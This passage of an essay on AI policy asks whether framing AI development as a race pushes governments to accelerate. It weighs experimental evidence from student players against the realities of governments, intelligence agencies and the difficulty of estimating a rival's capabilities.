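The naming experiment is good evidence that people can play the same game differently depending on its name, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a government. Students decide alone, within minutes, for a few dollars, and know little beyond what the experimenter tells them. Governments have intelligence agencies, long experience of their rivals, and departments that disagree with one another. They can also talk to the other side, and among the economics students, a chance to exchange promises removed nearly all of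 the difference. Promises may work less well between governments, however, because those students had met face to face and governments have more experience of breaking promises.

A label should matter most when people know least about the situation, which makes AI a worrying case. Nobody can count a rival's AI capabilities the way analysts count missile silos in satellite images, and nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how long a lead would last. An official who has to estimate these may take the values from the most familiar account of the race. The mistake needn't start on both sides. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice, so if governments behave at all like those players, one side that speeds up needlessly could lead the other to speed up in response.

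Race talk has therefore probably strengthened a competition that commerce and rivalry had already started, while the formal models behind it have had a much smaller effect. If China launched a national AGI project and its planning documents cited American declarations of a race as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy than any experiment with students can provide.
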